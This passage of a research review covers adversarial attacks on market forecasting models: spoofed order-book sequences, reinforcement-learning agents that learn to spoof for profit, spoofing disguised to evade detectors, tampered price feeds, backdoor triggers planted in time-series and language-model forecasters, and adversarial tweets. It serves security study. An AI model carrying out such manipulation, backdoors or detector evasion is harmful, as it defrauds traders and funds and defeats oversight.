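| LSTM | 31.21% | 40.46% |

The attacker's orders made up about 1% of the shares in the book. The LSTM was the easiest model to fool in this experiment, although it had lost the least accuracy in the earlier one on Ford. The researchers suspect that gradient masking explains the difference. A model with gradient masking is still vulnerable, but its gradient doesn't help an attacker much. An attack built on a different model doesn't need that gradient.

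The 40.46% figure looks large because its denominator includes only windows outside the target class that the LSTM classified correctly. The LSTM was right 36.4% of the time. If about two thirds of its correct forecasts were outside the target class, roughly 24% of all windows were eligible, and the counted changes amount to about 10% of all windows. The attack may also have changed forecasts that were already wrong, which would be just as useful to an attacker, but the measure excludes them.

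The penalty on size weakened the attack relatively little. In one comparison with 341 eligible inputs, a sequence built without the penalty fooled the model on 157 of them and made up 3.8% of the book. A sequence built with the penalty fooled it on 123 and made up 0.9%.

Even this version helps the attacker a good deal, because all three models use the same weighted average as input and the attacker knows this. A fund's competitors would have to guess which features its model uses.

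### How close this comes to spoofing

In the attacks on individual inputs, the orders gathered at the outer edge of the book, where spoofers often place theirs. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that optimisation can produce manipulation strategies already known from human traders. The resemblance may have a simpler explanation, because orders at the edge move the weighted average most. Attacks on a model that gave less weight to distant orders might look different.

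The universal sequences are easier to interpret. To produce a "down" forecast, one of them alternates between the two sides of the book, so that the average dips and then recovers. The paper describes this both as imitating downward momentum and as making the model expect the price to return to its earlier level. The second explanation fits the sequence better, because it ends with sell orders, which raise the average.

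Cancelling orders defines spoofing, but the simulated attacker never cancels its orders. They stay in the book until they trade or the minute ends. The attacker also makes no separate trade to profit from the false forecast, so the experiments measure only the part of a spoofing scheme that deceives a model.

### Would the orders fill, and would others react?

The simulation treats an order as filled as soon as anyone trades at its price. In the table above, a purchase of 100 shares removes the attacker's entire order for 500. A real exchange typically fills the earliest orders at each price first, so an order behind 1,000 others would survive that trade. The simulated orders therefore disappear too early, which may make the attack look weaker than it would be on a real exchange.

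The same rule makes unwanted trades more common than they would be in a real market, yet the average cost of an attack was below $1. Trades were rare at this timescale, and prices rose about as often as they fell, so gains and losses largely cancelled out. An attacker could still lose far more on a single attack. If $24,000 of orders to buy Ford shares all filled and the price then fell by 5 cents, the loss would be about $130. The average also excludes transaction fees, and in a real market a buy order is more likely to fill when the price is falling.

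A more serious limitation is that the market data is recorded, so other traders can't respond to the attacker. In a real market, some might follow the false signal and strengthen it, while others might trade against it. Either response would change market activity for the rest of the minute, and a sequence of orders computed on recorded data might no longer work.

Newer simulators may help to test this. In *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied neural networks that generate the stream of messages to an exchange and can therefore respond to an added order. They inserted 100 market orders of typical size, spaced so that they made up 10% of all market orders, and measured how far the price moved. They repeated each run with the inserted orders hidden from the network. The hidden orders still removed shares from the order book, so comparing the two runs separates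 the network's reaction from the mechanical effect of the trades.

All five networks produced a measurable price impact on all five shares tested. Recorded data produced none. The researchers described the impact as

$$I=a\,q^{\delta} ,$$

where $q$ is the cumulative amount traded as a share of the day's volume. In real markets $\delta$ is about 0.5, so doubling a large order moves the price about 1.4 times as far. The networks gave values between 0.63 and 1.21, which means 1.5 to 2.3 times as far. Real prices also fall back by a third to a half of the peak impact after such an order ends, but the simulated prices did not. These simulators would probably exaggerate how long an attack lasts. The benchmark also tests orders that trade immediately, and a spoofer's orders are meant to wait and disappear.

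Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, simulates how traders react to waiting orders. The artificial market has 1,000 traders who ignore the order book and ten fast traders who use it to predict short-term price moves. When a hand-written spoofing program placed false buy orders, the ten fast traders bid the price up and lost money. Smaller false orders caused less response and earned the program less. The spoofing worked partly because Byrd included traders who were vulnerable to it, so the experiment doesn't show how many such traders a real market contains.

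### Algorithms that learn to manipulate

Byrd then replaced the spoofing program with one that learned by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. He rewarded the program for trading profit and did not instruct it to spoof. It could buy at once, place a waiting buy order, sell, cancel, or do nothing. With waiting orders of 1,500 shares, it earned an average of about $121,000 per simulated day, and a separate detector rated its behaviour as close to spoofing. A version that could not place waiting orders or cancel them earned about $400.

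The ten book-reading traders together lost about $5 million a day, calculated by multiplying Byrd's averages by the number of traders. The learning program captured only 2.4% of that, and the rest went to traders who had nothing to do with the manipulation. The program also had rare but catastrophic losses, which Byrd suspects came from false orders that were filled by accident.

That risk may also matter in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas, 2024). The paper models a learning program that acts as a market maker, a trader that offers both to buy and to sell. The program spoofs more often as its tolerance for holding unwanted shares increases.

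An earlier experiment shows how much such results depend on the researchers' assumptions. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) represents trading as movement on a small grid towards a target level of growth. One square is blocked to represent a lack of willing buyers or sellers, and a spoofing action moves the blocked square. From one position, spoofing reaches the target in two steps, while honest trading takes four. When all actions had equal costs, spoofing was among the best choices in most positions. When the researchers raised the cost of each manipulative action from 1 to 4.53, as a fine might, only honest actions remained optimal. Making spoofing fail 90% of the time did not eliminate it. The model is useful for comparing penalties, but it does not show that a program can discover that false orders move prices, because the researchers built that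 effect into the grid.

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, remove the ready-made spoofing action. Their program simply chooses how much to buy or sell in each of 21 periods and must finish with no shares. It makes real trades and uses their price impact, with no false orders at all. If $v_t$ is the number of shares bought in period $t$, with sales counted as negative, the price follows

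$$S_t=S_{t-1}+b\,\operatorname{sign}(v_t)\,|v_t|^{0.1}+\sigma\xi_t ,$$

where $b$ sets the strength of the impact and the last term is random noise. Buying 20 shares one at a time raises the price by $20b$, while selling all 20 together lowers it by only about $1.35b$. A trader can therefore push the price up with small purchases and sell at the top, provided that a further cost, which grows with the square of each trade, doesn't consume the profit.

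After 500 practice runs, the program bought for 20 periods and sold everything in the last. Its average profit was small but statistically significant at low and medium volatility. At the highest volatility, which the researchers calculated from Microsoft's share price in 2018, none of the methods compared, including two that were given the exact price equation, made a significant profit. An exponent of 0.1 is also an extreme assumption, because doubling a trade then increases its lasting impact by only 7%.

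The program's reward formula gives another reason to doubt that it discovered the strategy from its profits. The reward in each period was the price times the number of shares bought, minus a cost, so the program was rewarded for buying even though buying uses up cash. When the researchers reversed the sign, the program sold first. The reward thus determined the direction of the early trades, and the requirement to finish with no shares forced the final one. Tsaknaki and colleagues also describe a 2020 experiment by Takanobu Mizuta in which an evolutionary search found a "pump-and-dump" pattern in an artificial market. That market was also designed to include traders the strategy could exploit, in this case ones who followed trends.

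### Disguising the orders

A manipulator also has to avoid detection. In *Market Manipulation*, Wang and Wellman trained a neural network to reshape a spoofer's orders until they resembled a market maker's. They trained a second network to tell the two apart. After each round, they retrained this detector on the disguised orders, then trained the first network against it again. They then ran the disguised orders in a simulated market to test whether the orders still moved the price.

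| Strategy | Average payoff | Share of the original price effect kept | Caught by the previous detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same trades, no false orders | 324 | 0 | – |
| Original spoofing | 411 | 1.00 | – |
| First disguise | 362 | 0.50 | 0.59% |
| Second disguise | 310 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Third disguise | 303 | 0.22 | 0% |
| Market maker | 121 | 0.15 | – |

Each disguise defeated the existing detector almost completely, and each retrained detector then caught all of the disguised orders. But the disguises became less useful each round. By the second round, the manipulator earned less than it would have from the same trades without false orders. The third disguise moved the price little more than an ordinary market maker would.

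The disguised orders gave a weaker signal because they were smaller and more evenly balanced between buying and selling. Some were also priced more aggressively and traded by accident. The experiment used only simulations in which the original spoofing had moved the price as intended by at least ten of the smallest price steps. This selection favours the manipulator. Wang and Wellman accept that a cleverer method might keep more of the effect. An attacker who targets one known model might also lose less of the effect by disguising the orders, since they would need to change only that model's forecast, while the spoofer in this experiment had to mislead a whole market.

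### Measuring how spoofable a book is

The value of a false order to a spoofer depends on the state of the order book when the order arrives. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, estimate this value for cryptocurrency exchanges. They use Hawkes processes, in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely, to produce inputs that record the size of recent orders and their distance from the best price. A neural network turns these inputs into probabilities for the next move in the mid-price, which they use to calculate whether a spoofer could expect to gain from adding a given order.

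A simplified version of the calculation shows what matters. Suppose a trader wants to sell $Q$ units, and a false buy order for $q$ units would raise the expected selling price by $g$. If the false order has probability $\pi$ of trading, and each unit bought by accident loses $\ell$, the expected gain is

$$Qg-\pi q\ell .$$

In an invented example, a trader has 1,000 units to sell and places a false order to buy 5,000 units. The false order raises the price by half a cent on average, and the trader loses 2 cents on each unit bought by accident. The trader gains 3 dollars on average if the false order trades 2% of the time, but loses 1 dollar on average if it trades 6% of the time. A small change in the chance of trading can therefore decide whether spoofing is profitable.

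Fabre and Challet found that, by their measure, 31% of large Bitcoin orders could have spoofed the market. They did not show that the traders intended to cancel those orders, and many of the traders may have been honest. The estimate also depends on assumptions about when a false order would trade.

Their results show that an order's distance from the best price is critical to its effect on later price moves. In Byrd's simulation, by contrast, distance made no difference within the range tested, probably because it had little influence on the simulated victims. In the weighted average used by Goldblum and colleagues, the most distant orders have the largest effect per share. The danger from a false order therefore depends heavily on how the victim's model summarises the order book, so an attack that succeeds against one summary may have little effect on another.

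## Attacks that alter the price data a model receives or learns from

An attacker can alter price data on its way to a model, or the stored data the model learns from, without placing any orders. This requires no trading capital, but it does require access to someone else's system.

### Getting access to the data

Nehemya and colleagues describe three ways to alter the prices a trader's model receives. An intruder can intercept the connection between a broker and one trader. A dishonest broker can alter the prices it sends to its customers. An intruder can also break into an honest broker's systems, so that the broker unknowingly passes on false prices. Control of a broker's feed affects every customer who uses it, not just one trader, and so would control of a market data company's feed. Luszczynski considers an attack through the software library that runs the model.

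Some trading systems discard abnormal values before they make a forecast, so an attacker has to keep changes to the price data small enough to pass for routine errors.

Altering a model's price data does not change the market price. If a model receives $100.02 for a share that trades at $100.00, the fund still buys at about $100.00. The attack can harm the fund only by changing the fund's trading decisions.

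### Computing one perturbation for many inputs

Nehemya and colleagues compute their targeted universal perturbation from past data. The attacker chooses a target forecast $y_t$, a minimum success rate $s$ and a maximum size $\epsilon$, and the algorithm then works as follows:

1. It starts with a perturbation $\delta$ of zero and divides the past price windows into batches.
2. It adds $\delta$ to every window in a batch and measures the share of forecasts that match the target. If the share is at least $s$, it moves to the next batch.
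3. If the share is too low, it looks for the smallest further change $r$ that would raise it to $s$:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \operatorname{share}\{f(x+\delta+r)=y_t\}\ge s .$$

4. It adds $r$ to $\delta$ and, if the result is longer than $\epsilon$, shrinks it back to that length.
5. After the last batch, it tests $\delta$ on all the windows. It stops if the success rate has reached $s$ and otherwise goes through the batches again, up to a fixed number of times.

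The search in step 3 uses a targeted version of the iterated gradient method. If the algorithm never reaches $s$, the attacker has to accept a lower success rate or a larger change.

The researchers used one-minute prices of S&P 500 shares from September 2017 to February 2018. They trained three networks on the data up to 1 January: a plain network with five hidden layers, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters along the whole series, and an LSTM. They computed a separate perturbation for each combination of share and network, always with the aim of making the network predict "up". The perturbations were based on only 120 windows of 25 minutes from the next three trading days. The researchers then tested them on six weekly sets from the following weeks, each with 100 windows that preceded a rise and 100 that preceded a fall.

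### What a 92% success rate means

On Google, Amazon, BlackRock, IBM and Apple stocks, the attacked networks forecast "up" for more than 92% of inputs on average. Without the attack, the figure was about 50%. This estimate comes from a second experiment on 15 stocks, in which the researchers also counted how many forecasts changed. It subtracts the percentage of forecasts that changed from the final percentage of "up" forecasts, assuming that the perturbation changed forecasts only from "down" to "up".

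| Average share price | Average price change | "Up" after attack | Forecasts changed | Implied "up" before attack | Implied share of "down" forecasts reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,100 | 26.6 cents | 91.35% | 41.41% | 49.9% | 83% |
| $545 | 15.2 cents | 89.55% | 39.58% | 50.0% | 79% |
| $141 | 3.6 cents | 93.93% | 43.93% | 50.0% | 88% |

The last column excludes forecasts that already suited the attacker. By that measure, the headline rate of 92% falls to about 84%, which is the share of "down" forecasts that the attack reversed. This is still a very strong result for changes of 0.02% to 0.03% of the price.

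The attack generally became less successful as the test weeks moved further from the data used to build it. The exception was the week of 2 to 8 February 2018, when share prices fell sharply several times and the success rate was lower than in any other week, including the one after it. Nehemya and colleagues suggest that a perturbation built on normal market data is less likely to produce an "up" forecast from a window of steep falls. Its fixed size may also matter, because a change of a few cents has less effect when prices are moving by dollars.

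### Why one perturbation fooled all three networks

Perturbations built for one network and tested on another produced the forecast the attacker wanted for 93% to 95% of inputs on IBM and Apple shares. Nehemya and colleagues attribute this to shared preprocessing, since the same code computed the same 17 features for all three networks.

The weakness can come from a feature the model uses. Suppose a share closes at 100.04, 100.03, 100.02, 100.01 and 100.00 dollars in five successive minutes. The slope of the closing prices, one of the features, is −1 cent per minute. If an attacker changes the five prices by −4, −2, 0, +2 and +4 cents, the slope becomes +1 cent per minute. The changes average 2.4 cents in size, or 0.024% of the price, and the average of the five prices stays the same. Any network that relies on this slope receives the opposite signal, whatever its architecture.

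The attacker in this test knows the features and trains on the same data as the victim, so the attack is closer to grey-box than to black-box, the researchers' term for it. A fund that computes different features, or reads the order book instead, might be much harder to fool. As the researchers point out, the result is more worrying for traders who use the same open-source software.

The three networks had the same inputs, the same training data and nearly the same accuracy (66% to 68%), so they probably learned similar rules, and strong transfer between them is not surprising. That result is weaker evidence about transfer between firms that compete by finding different signals. A less accurate model might be easier to push from "down" to "up", but its owner might also ignore most of its forecasts.

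Because the test sets are balanced, a network that forecasts "up" for 92% of inputs must be right between 42% and 58% of the time, a loss of roughly 8 to 26 percentage points of accuracy. The researchers did not measure what a trading strategy would have lost.

### Raising or lowering a numerical forecast

Many models predict a series of future prices instead of a class, so an attacker has no boundary to cross and must choose a shape for the forecast. The calculation is simplest for a linear model. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2016 attack by Alfeld and colleagues on a model that predicts each value as a weighted sum of the preceding ones, then feeds its predictions back in to look further ahead. A change $\delta$ to the recent inputs shifts the whole forecast by $W\delta$, where the matrix $W$ depends only on the model's weights. If $\hat y$ is the ordinary forecast and $t$ the path the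 attacker wants, the attacker solves

$$\min_\delta\;\sum_h w_h\big(\hat y_h+(W\delta)_h-t_h\big)^2$$

within a limit on the size of $\delta$. The weights $w_h$ say which future dates matter most. This problem has an exact solution that a standard optimiser can find.

The white-box attack was tested on synthetic series and real natural-gas prices. With a total budget of 10%, it produced marked spikes or dips at chosen dates. Zeng and colleagues class it as poisoning, but it is an attack at prediction time, because the model stays fixed and only its latest inputs change.

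### Changing the slope of a forecast

Luszczynski's attacks on N-HiTS, a neural network that combines forecasts made at several time scales, aim at the trend. Their loss is

$$J=\begin{cases}c\,e^{-t\,d\,m} & \text{if } t=1\text{ or }t=-1\\ c\,m^2 & \text{if } t=0\end{cases}$$

where $m$ is the slope of the forecast, $t$ is the desired direction (1 for up, −1 for down, 0 for flat), and $c$ and $d$ are positive constants. The exponential makes a slope in the wrong direction very costly. The attacker needs the model's parameters but not the future price.

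Luszczynski trained a forecasting network on ten years of daily prices for 360 S&P 500 shares and attacked its forecasts for 72 others. The attack changes the daily prices, and the software then recalculates the moving averages and other features from the altered prices. This is more realistic than changing each feature separately, because an attacker who tampers with the price feed controls only the prices.

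As described earlier, a 2% allowance doubled the slope; a 0.5% allowance raised it by about 30%. Downward attacks reduced the end-point slope to about zero and the best-fit slope to −0.005. Raising a forecast is a different task from changing its slope, since an older method that simply aimed for higher prices raised the end-point slope by only about 10% and slightly lowered the best-fit slope.

These slopes are for a 200-day series that Luszczynski built by averaging overlapping 20-day forecasts. The end-point attack added about $7 to the rise over that period, or roughly 3 cents a day. A trader who acts on a single 20-day forecast might see a much smaller difference. The method also optimises 300 days of prices together, including later prices that a real attacker would not yet know.

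Luszczynski also tried a generative adversarial network, which pairs a network that produces artificial data with another that learns to tell them from real data. The first network received 99 days of real returns for one share and had to produce a similar series that also made N-HiTS forecast a steeper rise. It raised the average best-fit slope of the forecasts from −0.002 to 0.217, but the perturbation was not small. The artificial returns averaged −0.10% a day, compared with 0.06% for the real ones, a difference that would leave the price about 14% lower after 99 days.

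The generator had learned to produce nearly the same shape every time, an early rise followed by a steep fall, after which N-HiTS predicted a rebound. A separate detector distinguished real series from artificial ones with 93% accuracy, but the same kind of detector did little better than chance against the direct slope attacks.

Luszczynski proposes delivering an attack through malicious code in the package that loads the forecasting model. The code would alter the prices after any input filter had checked them, and could restore the gradient calculations that deployed models usually switch off. An outsider would have to tamper with a finished package, while a member of the development team could add the code before release. The proposal shows why the software around a model needs protection, but it weakens the case for a subtle perturbation, because someone who can rewrite the prediction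 code could usually replace the forecast itself.

### Shaping frequencies and choosing the moment

A Fourier transform describes a series as a sum of waves, from slow trends to rapid fluctuations. Feng and colleagues use it because forecasting networks tend to learn slow patterns better than fast ones, and because a crude high-frequency perturbation can spoil the natural look of the data. Their attack, Fre-CW, minimises

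$$J=\alpha J_{\text{freq}}+(1-\alpha)J_{\text{time}} .$$

The time part penalises large changes to the input and the distance between the forecast and the target. The frequency part applies the same penalties to their Fourier transforms. The attack is white-box. The data cover electricity transformers, electricity use and weather, but include no financial series.

The researchers tested Fre-CW on PatchTST, a network that divides a series into short segments. Averaged over the six datasets, the absolute distance between the forecast and the attacker's target was 0.313 without an attack, 0.241 with projected gradient descent and 0.200 with Fre-CW. The same optimiser without the frequency part reached 0.211, so most of the improvement did not come from using frequencies.

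The target was built from the true future values, so an attack that hit it exactly would produce a forecast only 10% from the truth, which could easily be more accurate than the ordinary forecast. The experiment shows that the attack can steer a forecast towards a given series, but not that the resulting forecasts would mislead anyone.

INTARG, an attack by Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues, is designed to cause the largest possible forecasting error. It alters the data only when the prediction interval is unusually wide, using an ordinary gradient-based perturbation that requires access to the model's parameters. It was tested on electricity data, not financial data.

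The reported 2.42-fold increase in error is relative to an attack that ignores the interval width, not to clean forecasts. INTARG's advantage over that attack depended on the size of the perturbation. With iterated gradient steps on one dataset, the smallest perturbation allowed led to an error of 0.280 under INTARG and 0.129 under the other attack, while the largest led to 0.310 and 0.287. Timing seems to matter most when the attacker can change very little. Wide intervals in a market often come with volatile prices. Nehemya and colleagues' precomputed perturbation worked worst when prices were volatile, so it is unclear whether the same timing rule would help in a market.

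### Pretrained and language-model forecasters

Some newer forecasting models are trained on large collections of time series, or adapt a language model, and then predict series that were not in their training data. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) attacked three kinds in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*. TimeGPT was trained only on time series, LLMTime writes numbers as text and uses a general language model to continue them, and Time-LLM converts a series into a form that a language model can process.

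The attacker can query the model but doesn't know its parameters or the future values, and tries to make the forecast resemble random noise. The attacker adds a small random signal to the input and observes whether the forecast moves towards or away from the target noise to estimate a gradient. As the formula is written, the estimate depends on a single random signal, so the attacker learns only whether to apply that signal's pattern of rises and falls or its reverse. A more thorough search would probably do more damage.

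One of the five datasets was financial and contained daily exchange rates for eight currencies from 1990 to 2016. The models read 96 days of rates and forecast the next 48. The attacker could change each value by 2% of the dataset's mean. The table gives the mean absolute error.

| Model | Clean data | Random noise | Attack | Rise under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeGPT | 0.368 | 0.413 | 0.556 | 51% |
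| LLMTime with GPT-3.5 | 0.146 | 0.179 | 0.224 | 53% |
| LLMTime with GPT-4 | 0.152 | 0.182 | 0.199 | 31% |
| LLMTime with LLaMa 2 | 0.167 | 0.185 | 0.213 | 28% |
| LLMTime with Mistral | 0.274 | 0.298 | 0.303 | 11% |
| Time-LLM with GPT-2 | 0.188 | 0.194 | 0.256 | 36% |
| iTransformer | 0.151 | 0.166 | 0.178 | 18% |
| TimesNet | 0.184 | 0.195 | 0.194 | 5% |

The last two models are specialised networks trained on the exchange-rate data, and they lost less accuracy than most of the others. The researchers conclude that forecasters based on language models are generally less robust. The evidence supports this only loosely, because the attack on the Mistral version was barely more effective than random noise, and TimeGPT's error rose by only 3% on one electricity dataset. All the language models date from 2023 or earlier. A 2% change would also be a large one-day move for a major currency,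 so a trader might well notice it.

Query access is a more plausible assumption for a public forecasting service than for a fund's private model, because anyone who can buy the service's forecasts can practise on the same model that a fund uses. Some attacks need no queries. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* reports attacks that were built without any knowledge of the forecaster and were effective on traffic, river-flow and births data.

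Research on pretrained forecasters has continued mainly in energy. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) studies the pretrained forecasters TimeGPT, Time-LLM and TimesFM in an electricity market, where corrupted meter readings can bias forecasts and lead to wrong decisions. The problem is similar to that of a corrupted price feed, but evidence from share prices is still missing.

### Poisoned training data

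The attacks described so far change the inputs to a trained model. If the attacker stops, the model forecasts normally from the next clean input. Poisoning changes the training data, so the error becomes part of the model and lasts until its owner retrains or repairs it. The attacker has to act before training, without knowing exactly what the finished model will be like.

The simplest method is to change labels. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Gallagher and colleagues on share prices and futures returns. Gallagher's team trained a network on unaltered data and used a backtest to calculate the profit from each training window. They then swapped the "buy" and "sell" labels of the least profitable windows and retrained the network. Swapping 10% of the labels increased trading losses by more than 130%.

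This is one of the few poisoning results on financial data, and it measures losses instead of forecast error. However, a trading firm normally calculates such labels on its own computers, using price data. An attacker would need to access those computers or alter the historical prices enough to change the labels.

### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a more selective kind of poisoning. The model forecasts normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input, and then it produces a forecast the attacker chose. *The Target Betrays the Trigger* (2026) summarises the poisoned training examples as

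$$Y=Y_0+T\Delta ,$$

where $Y_0$ is the true continuation of a series, $\Delta$ is the false deviation, and $T$ is 1 if the input ends with the trigger and 0 otherwise. The model learns to add $\Delta$ only when the trigger is present. The attacker therefore needs access twice, once to the training data and again to the live input, but can skip the search for a perturbation at prediction time.

*BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first backdoor attack on models that forecast several related series at once. Image backdoors attach a trigger to a finished picture and change its label. This method can't be copied directly to time series, because the trigger and the false continuation both become part of the same record, and a training window may contain only a piece of either.

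BackTime poisons the moments that a clean model forecasts worst, because these proved the easiest to corrupt. A second network generates the triggers from recent values and from correlations between the series. In simplified form, the attacker solves two problems, one inside the other:

$$\min_g\;J_{\text{attack}}\big(f(x+g;\theta^*),\,p\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta J_{\text{train}}(\theta;\text{data poisoned with }g\text{ and }p).$$

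Here $g$ is the trigger and $p$ is the false pattern. The inner problem represents the victim's training, and the outer problem is to find the trigger that works best after that training. The attacker does not know the victim's model, so the method uses a surrogate model and alternates between updating it and updating the trigger generator.

The tests used traffic, weather and electricity-transformer data, none of it financial. The researchers poisoned 3% of time points in 30% of the series. Each trigger lasted four steps, and the false pattern covered seven of the 12 forecast steps. On one traffic dataset, the average distance between the forecast and the false pattern fell from 35.6 to 17.5. Poisoning raised the ordinary forecasting error only slightly, from 17.3 to 18.2, so the poisoned models reproduced the false pattern about as accurately as they forecast real traffic. Random triggers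 also reduced the distance, to 22.0, which suggests that much of the effect comes from planting any consistent association and less from the trigger's design.

In BackTime, the false pattern has to follow the trigger immediately. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction by encoding the desired delay in the trigger, and the delay can differ between series. The paper gives the example of a forecast that shows a share rising several days later, but the tests used only traffic, weather and electrical transformer data. On the weather data, the average distance between the forecast and the false pattern was 3.5, compared with 23.2 for BackTime. BackTime was not designed for variable delays, so the comparison favours the newer method.

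*Mind the Intention* (2026) describes a backdoor attack that targets the decisions a power-network operator bases on forecasts. A market attacker would have a similar goal, because a false forecast helps the attacker only if it changes a trade. The paper does not cover forecasters based on language models.

Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BadTime*, extend backdoors to forecasts of up to 720 steps, using seven datasets that include exchange rates. They assume that the victim sends its data and model design for training to an outside company that the attacker controls. The attacker can change the training procedure as well as the data, which is much more access than BackTime requires.

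The method places pieces of the trigger in the series that most influence the target, at the delays where the correlation is strongest. It also gives the few poisoned examples extra weight in training. In the exchange-rate test, six networks forecast 96 steps ahead. The average distance between their forecasts and the false pattern fell from 0.55 in clean models to 0.20, while BackTime lowered it only to 0.51. For iTransformer, the most affected network, the distance fell from 0.54 to 0.11, and the error on clean inputs stayed at 0.22.

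The trigger replaces 14 values in each of two series, out of an input of 96. Xiang and colleagues keep it smooth and within the historical range, and two anomaly detectors flagged it hardly more often than clean data. Exchange rates are public, though, so anyone who compared the altered feed with another source would find the 14 days of false rates, which a detector that examines only that feed might miss.

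The victim may also try to remove the backdoor by training the delivered model further on clean data. In tests on transformer and weather data, doing this with 10% of the original training data removed only 29% to 65% of the backdoor's effect. Using half the data removed 86% to 95%, but the victim then repeats much of the training it paid someone else to do. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed close to normal throughout, so the victim could not use it to check whether the backdoor was still there.

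## Attacks on models that read tweets and headlines

Few people can alter a fund's price feed, but anyone can post a tweet, and companies write their own press releases. A forecasting model that uses text may be reading the words of people who own the shares they write about. However, text is harder to perturb than a price because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, such as 0.02%.

### From text to a trade

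Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, built a system that trades ten large US companies based on headlines. A language model first identifies which of these companies a headline is about, and the system discards headlines about other companies. FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, then gives the headline a sentiment score between −1 and 1. The system averages each company's scores for the day, then averages these daily scores over the last seven days.

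A separate neural network forecasts the next day's price from 50 days of prices and trading volumes. If $\Delta_t$ is the predicted change as a fraction of today's price and $\bar s_t$ is the seven-day sentiment score, the combined signal is

$$\Sigma_t=w_p\,\Delta_t+w_n\,\bar s_t,\qquad w_p+w_n=1 .$$

The system buys the share if the signal is above a threshold, sells it short if the signal is below the negative of that threshold, and otherwise holds cash. In a 14-month backtest, the price network alone earned 7.9%, and adding FinBERT's scores raised the return to 19.2%.

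Trading systems differ in how much weight they give a single story or tweet. *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* (2026) describes a system that merges related coverage into one summary before scoring it, so a story doesn't gain influence just because many outlets repeat it. In *Using Stock Prices as Ground Truth in Sentiment Analysis* (2018), a program scores all tweets about a share from the past hour and buys or sells according to a 50% threshold. A significant number of its decisions rested on a single tweet.

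The amount of text about a company probably matters most when the company is small. *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* cites research by Lopez-Lira and Tang in which GPT-4's headline scores predicted price moves especially well for smaller stocks and negative news. Small companies also tend to get less coverage, so one misleading text could strongly affect a forecast where the scores are most useful.

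### Adding text and replacing it

An adding attack gives the model a new text alongside all the genuine ones, while a replacing attack substitutes an altered text for a genuine one. A Twitter user can add a tweet but can't edit anyone else's. To replace a headline, an outsider would have to get into the publisher's or news vendor's systems, or intercept the connection to the fund. Rizvani and colleagues surveyed 27 finance professionals, and 16 said that data providers such as Bloomberg or Refinitiv prepare the news their models use. Altering a text is easier for its author, since a company can word its press release to suit a model before anyone else receives it.

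Suppose a model averages the scores of $n$ texts to get $\bar s$. Adding a text with score $a$ changes the average by $(a-\bar s)/(n+1)$. A new order changes the weighted average price of an order book by a formula of the same form. Replacing a text that has score $s_i$ with one that has score $a$ changes the average by $(a-s_i)/n$. The table uses five invented tweets.

| Attack | Tweet scores | Average |
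|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.26 |
| Add a tweet scored −0.6 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.6 | 0.12 |
| Replace the first tweet with it | −0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.04 |

Only replacement turns the average negative, because it also removes the most favourable tweet. With 50 genuine tweets and the same starting average, adding the tweet would lower the average by less than 0.02.

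### Choosing a tweet, a word and a synonym

*A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who can only add new tweets. The attacker picks a genuine tweet about a company, changes a word, and posts the result as a quote of the original. Because the copy resembles a tweet the model already accepts, it is likely to pass the filter that selects relevant tweets.

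The attacker has to choose which tweet to copy, which word to change, and what to change it to. Xie and colleagues treat these as one optimisation problem with three sets of on-off switches. The switch $m_i$ selects tweet $i$, $z_{ij}$ selects word $j$ in that tweet, and $u_{ijk}$ selects the $k$-th synonym for that word. If $c$ is the day's tweets and $S(c)$ holds the synonyms, the altered tweets are

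$$c'=(1-m z)\,c+m z\,u\,S(c),$$

where the multiplication works word by word. Each word keeps its original form unless the switches select both it and its tweet. The attacker then solves

$$\min_{m,z,u}\;L(c'\cup c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i m_i\le b_s,\quad \sum_j z_{ij}\le b_w,\quad \sum_k u_{ijk}=1 .$$

The loss $L$ falls as the model moves away from the correct forecast. The budget $b_s$ limits the number of tweets, and $b_w$ limits the number of changed words per tweet. The input is $c'\cup c$ because the attacker adds tweets and the genuine ones remain. The attacker can add tweets only on the current day, since the model already has the tweets from earlier days.

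If an attacker may replace one word in one of five 15-word tweets, and each word has ten synonyms, there are 750 possible changes, and a computer could try them all. If the attacker may replace two words in each of two tweets, there are more than a billion.

Gradient methods can't search through on-off switches directly, so Xie and colleagues let the switches take values between 0 and 1. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, which makes it possible to calculate a mixture of several words even though no such word exists. For the synonyms, the weights in the mixture are

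$$\hat u_k=\frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_l e^{u_l}} .$$

To choose words and tweets, the method gives each one a switch that can take any value between 0 and 1, and adjusts the switches by projected gradient descent. It does not mix the options here, because mixing all the words of a tweet would collapse them into one imaginary word. During the search, it adds copies of all the tweets so that each switch has a gradient. At the end, it keeps only the choices with the highest values. The search usually converged within four rounds.

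This procedure adjusts the choices of tweets, words and synonyms together. A second procedure alternates between testing which tweets and words increase the model's error most and using the mixture method to choose the synonyms.

### What one changed word achieved

Xie and colleagues attacked StockNet, an established model that combines tweets and prices, as well as two simpler networks. The data contain 10,824 cases for 88 stocks from 2014 to 2016, including 1,408 for testing. Each case pairs tweets and past prices with the stock's move the next day. The researchers kept only rises of more than 0.55% and falls of more than 0.5%.

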